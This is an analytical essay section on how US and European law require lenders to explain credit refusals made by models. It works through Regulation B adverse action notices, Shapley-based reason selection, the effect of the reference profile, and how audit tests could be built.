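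$$\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_L-f_R-\beta^{\top}x_S)^2\bigr]\;<\;\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_R-\beta^{\top}x_{S'})^2\bigr]$$

where *S* is the set of features in the summary and *S′* is the set that a simple model could use. In words, the regulator should allow complex models when its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than its own ideal model. The result assumes that both sides measure loss by squared error, that they care about the same population, and that the regulator knows how the data are distributed.

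Blattner and colleagues also prove that the regulator does better when the summary contains the features that best capture the disagreement. Most explanation software instead tries to capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible. If the worry is a gap between groups, the summary should contain the features that best predict a person's group, even if they are weak predictors of repayment.

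They tried this on the files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables, while the simple models and the summaries used five. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 0.093 |
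| Simple models only | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.103 |

Restricting the summary worked better than restricting the model on both counts. This doesn't refute Rudin, because she argues for the best interpretable model a developer can find, and a regression on five features may fall well short of that. The zero in the last row depends on the 85% cut-off. Average predicted repayment still differed by four points between the groups, so a different cut-off could produce a gap. The researchers also had to use names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a minority.

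In this scheme, the lender no longer chooses the explanation, which removes the second step in Bordt and colleagues' argument. However, the regulator must know in advance what kind of misconduct it is looking for and be able to get a true summary. A summary of the whole model also does not explain why any particular applicant was refused.

### Who writes the specification

Precise rules can therefore take most of the choice of explanation away from the lender, but somebody else then has to make it. In the example of the 30-year-old woman, whoever prescribed distance instead of the number of changes has decided that she won't hear that her sex made a difference, and no cryptographic or mathematical proof can correct that decision.

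Moving the choice to someone without a stake in the individual case is still worthwhile. A regulator that publishes a specification beforehand doesn't know which applicants the specification will affect, has to treat all lenders alike, and can face public criticism for choosing badly. Much of this benefit disappears if lenders write the specification, since they can check its effects on their own models before proposing it.

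The lender also still chooses the model, so a specification needs to come with a right for examiners to run the model on cases they pick themselves. Banning black boxes would narrow the lender's choice further. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting. A lender with several equally accurate one-sentence rules could still adopt the easiest one to defend.

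## Whether a legal duty to give reasons can be turned into a test

US lenders have had to give reasons to applicants they refuse since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. In the fifty years since, officials have specified what the reasons must contain in more detail than the European laws do.

### What the US rules require

A lender that denies credit, closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit must send the customer an adverse action notice or say how to request one. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the notice to be specific and give the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

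The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains these rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender used a scoring system, the notice can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must disclose the real reason even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. "Age of automobile" is the example.
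- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, without "too short".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules settle much of the earlier loan example, in which a lender denies anyone with a low income or a missed payment. A notice that gave the applicant's postcode as the reason would be unlawful, because the lender never scored it. The commentary also requires a lender to disclose any automatic-denial factor that led to a refusal. A low income and a missed payment each lead to automatic denial, so the notice for an applicant with both should name both.

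But if the lender denied only people with both faults, the lawful notice would be the same. Since the lender doesn't have to say how the factors counted, the applicant can't tell whether fixing one fault would be enough.

The commentary also helps decide whether to cite a purchased summary or the facts behind it, a choice that theories of explanation leave open. A lender that refuses someone because her credit report shows overdue debts must mention the overdue debts, not just say that it used a credit report. When a decision combines a scoring system with an employee's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed.

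An auditor could turn most of these rules into checks:

| Requirement | Possible check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Only factors the lender scored | Change the factor and see whether the score can change | Very little |
| Accurate descriptions | Compare the wording with the data behind the factor | How broad a label can be |
| Specific reasons | Reject notices that cite only a score or a policy | How much detail is enough |
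| No principal reason left out | Rank the factors and compare the ranking with the notice | How to rank them, and where to stop |

The last requirement is the hardest, and the commentary gives two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and give as reasons the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, but the commentary doesn't define "substantially similar".

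### Which rules are in force

Much of the recent guidance on algorithms is no longer in effect. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex models, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the agency's sample form when none of the listed reasons fits.

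The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons remained in force because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. In a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the agency restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026, but the description is so close to the 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two.

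A larger change followed in 2026, when a new rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal government's audit office. The rule amended the parts of Regulation B on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend this. Regulation B now says the Act does not provide for that test.

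The duty to send notices did not change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by a consumer law centre that opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts left untouched. The current official commentary still contains the provisions described above. The rule faces at least two lawsuits. One is before a federal court in Washington, D.C., and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

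If the rule stands, it weakens the case for replacing explanations with tests of outcomes, at least in US lending. An unexplained gap between two groups' refusal rates would no longer be enough for a claim under Regulation B. NCLC points out that people could still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other loans. A claim under Regulation B would have to show that the lender intended to treat people differently. This makes the lender's stated reasons more important, because a false reason can be evidence that the lender was hiding that intent.

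### A procedure from a large bank

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a way to choose the reasons for an adverse credit decision made by a machine-learning model. They all worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The bank chooses a reference profile that its model would approve. It groups closely related features, such as several measures of overdue debt. It then uses Baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score among the groups. The groups with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

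The score is the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of default. If the model is a weighted sum, the share of factor *k* is simply

$$E_k=b_k\,(x_k^D-x_k^A)$$

where *b* is the weight, *x*ᴰ the declined applicant's value and *x*ᴬ the approved reference value. When factors interact, a factor's share is its average effect over all switching orders, as in the loan example. Nair and colleagues consider an exact calculation practical for up to about 20 factors. The procedure therefore avoids the problem in the 2022 circular's footnote, because there is no approximation to validate.

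They tried it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features each. The model was a neural network that they had constrained so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. It refused anyone with a predicted risk of default above 25%. The reference profile took a favourable value for each feature and had a predicted risk of only 1.6%. These are the shares for two refused applicants:

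| Group of features | Applicant with a 29% risk | Applicant with an 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Overdue debt | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of credit limits in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first notice would cite the age of the applicant's credit history and the number of credit inquiries. The second would cite overdue debt and the age of the credit history.

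Grouping affects the second notice. Without it, two separate measures of overdue debt have the largest shares, and the age of the credit history comes third. A notice with room for two reasons would have listed nearly the same reason twice and left out the applicant's short credit history.

But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group doesn't identify which item in it the notice should name. An applicant may be using most of her available credit because she owes a lot or because her limit is low, and she would need to respond differently to each. A lender also can't generally get a group's share by adding the shares of its features. For the applicant with the 86% risk, the shares for the two measures of her balances add up to −0.17 when calculated separately, but the share for their group is −0.33.

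Nair and colleagues also want lenders to avoid models whose predicted risk jumps, as it does in decision trees. These models can give very different scores to two nearly identical people, and Nair and colleagues say nobody could explain such a rule to applicants. That claim is too strong, because "We refuse anyone who earns less than £45,000" is a rule with a jump and is easy to explain. Someone who earns £44,900 may find it arbitrary, but that is a complaint about whether the rule is justified.

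### How the reference profile changes the reasons

The bank's choice of reference profile can change the whole notice. Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum,

$$s=-2.4-0.1\,Y+0.02\,U+0.2\,Q+0.6\,M$$

where *s* is the log-odds of default, *Y* is the length of the credit history in years, *U* the percentage of credit limits in use, *Q* the number of recent credit inquiries and *M* the number of missed payments. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%, which corresponds to a score of about −1.1. The applicant has a four-year history, uses 80% of her limits, and has four inquiries and one missed payment. Her score is 0.2, a risk of 55%.

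The table compares her with three profiles. The first is a very strong customer, much like the reference in the bank's demonstration. The other two are averages of the kinds the official commentary describes. Each number in brackets is that factor's share of the difference in scores.

| Factor | Applicant | Strong customer | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
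| Years of credit history | 4 | 24 (2.0) | 18 (1.4) | 6 (0.2) |
| Credit limits in use | 80% | 30% (1.0) | 40% (0.8) | 70% (0.2) |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 0 (0.8) | 1 (0.6) | 2 (0.4) |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.54) | 0.1 (0.54) |
| Risk of default | 55% | 1.5% | 4% | 24% |
| Two main reasons | | History, limits in use | History, limits in use | Missed payment, inquiries |

The notices based on the last two columns have no reason in common, yet the commentary expressly allows both methods. The model is as simple as possible and every number is exact, so the reasons differ only because of whom the lender compares her with.

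Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with a profile close to the approval line, on three legal grounds. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first method in the commentary on the rules uses people who only just passed. Congress also wanted notices to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an outstanding customer can draw attention to strengths that nobody needs for approval. The bank's procedure allows a profile close to the line, although its demonstration used one far from it.

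The argument from purpose is good, but the argument from the text is weaker, because the commentary's second method compares the applicant with everyone. No one could reasonably accuse a lender of breaking the rules for using that method.

Comparing an applicant with people who just passed doesn't always identify the most useful change either. In the example, reducing her credit use from 80% to just under 15% would alone be enough to get the applicant approved. The comparison ranks credit use joint last, because people who just passed use nearly as much of their credit as she does. Removing the missed payment and all four inquiries would also get her approved, but she can't do that if the records are correct.

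Nair and colleagues consider setting each applicant's reference to the nearest point at which that applicant would be approved, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. They worry that the approval line is estimated from data, and that a bank would struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

### When two factors work together

The law gives less guidance when a model's factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Overdue debt independently raises them by 3, and credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice that gives two reasons would therefore name overdue debt and inquiries.

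But correcting either factor in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice. If the lender's record of her credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

A regulator could instead rank each factor by how much the score would fall if that factor alone changed. This works here, but under the "or" rule in the loan example it gives both faults zero, so the notice could omit both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against always splitting joint effects, but they don't offer a replacement rule. The commentary doesn't provide one either. It requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them.

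They also mention that FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested commercial tools for producing these notices in 2023 and judged the reasons by different criteria. A lender that buys a tool because it did well in a test therefore also accepts that test's criteria for a principal reason.

Access to the data can make up for some omissions. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Colorado's new law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. The applicant whose credit use was wrongly recorded could then find the error even if the notice didn't mention it. But she would have to look through all the data, which a short list of reasons is partly meant to spare her.

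### What legal experts made of explanations in Europe

The European duty is to give information that helps people contest a decision, and this is harder to reduce to a ranking of factors. *The explanation dialogues* asked legal experts whether standard explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers invented a case in which a bank's automated system decides on a customer's credit application. They showed the experts several kinds of explanation, some for the single decision and some for the whole system. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe similar applicants who got a different result.

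Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. They sorted the answers into themes without testing a hypothesis set in advance. The experts found that the explanations lacked information and were hard to understand. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' opinions on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights.

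The researchers chose nine people for their expertise, so the study can't show what lawyers in general think. They also designed it while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, well before the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 on what an explanation must contain. The experts may therefore have been unsure partly because the law was unsettled. Still, their emphasis on whether people can use an explanation agrees with the Court's later reasoning.

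These experts would probably have been even less satisfied with a US notice, which can consist of two or three factor names. In guidelines quoted by the study, EU data protection authorities suggest telling people which kinds of data a company uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile from them, and how the profile affects the decision. US notices don't have to include most of this. The US duty is easier to test partly because it requires so little. An auditor can check whether a lender scored "length of residence", but doesn't need to check whether the notice explains why residence matters.

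### What a standard would have to settle

Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but a standard can define its terms precisely without giving an auditor anything to measure. The draft ISO/IEC specification of 2025, for example, allowed an explanation to be a justification that the system had not used in reaching its decision. A US lender that relied on that definition could send an unlawful notice.

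A standard for adverse action notices would need to fix the reference profile, the grouping of features, the treatment of joint effects and the number of reasons. It would also need to set how far a lender's ranking can differ from the official one without failing. The example with four factors shows why the choice of profile can't be treated as a technical detail.

A regulator could build a useful test without settling every choice. It could publish a few acceptable reference profiles and ways of treating joint effects, then have an auditor list the main reasons for a decision under each combination. A lender would have to name any factor that appeared on every list and could not name one that appeared on none. It could choose among the rest, as long as it used the same method for every applicant.

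This test would catch a lender that hid a dominant reason, but it would sometimes constrain the lender very little. In the four-factor example, no factor appears in every column when each notice gives two reasons, so the lender could send either notice. Allowing four reasons solves the problem in that example because the notice would name all the factors. A model with hundreds of features would still have the problem unless the lender first combined them into a few broad groups, which would make the reasons less specific.

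Someone also has to run the test. In its 2025 withdrawal notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, and that state and other federal agencies had overlapping powers. A refused applicant who suspects her notice is incomplete can't run the test herself, because the notice lists some factors but doesn't include the model or the reference profile.
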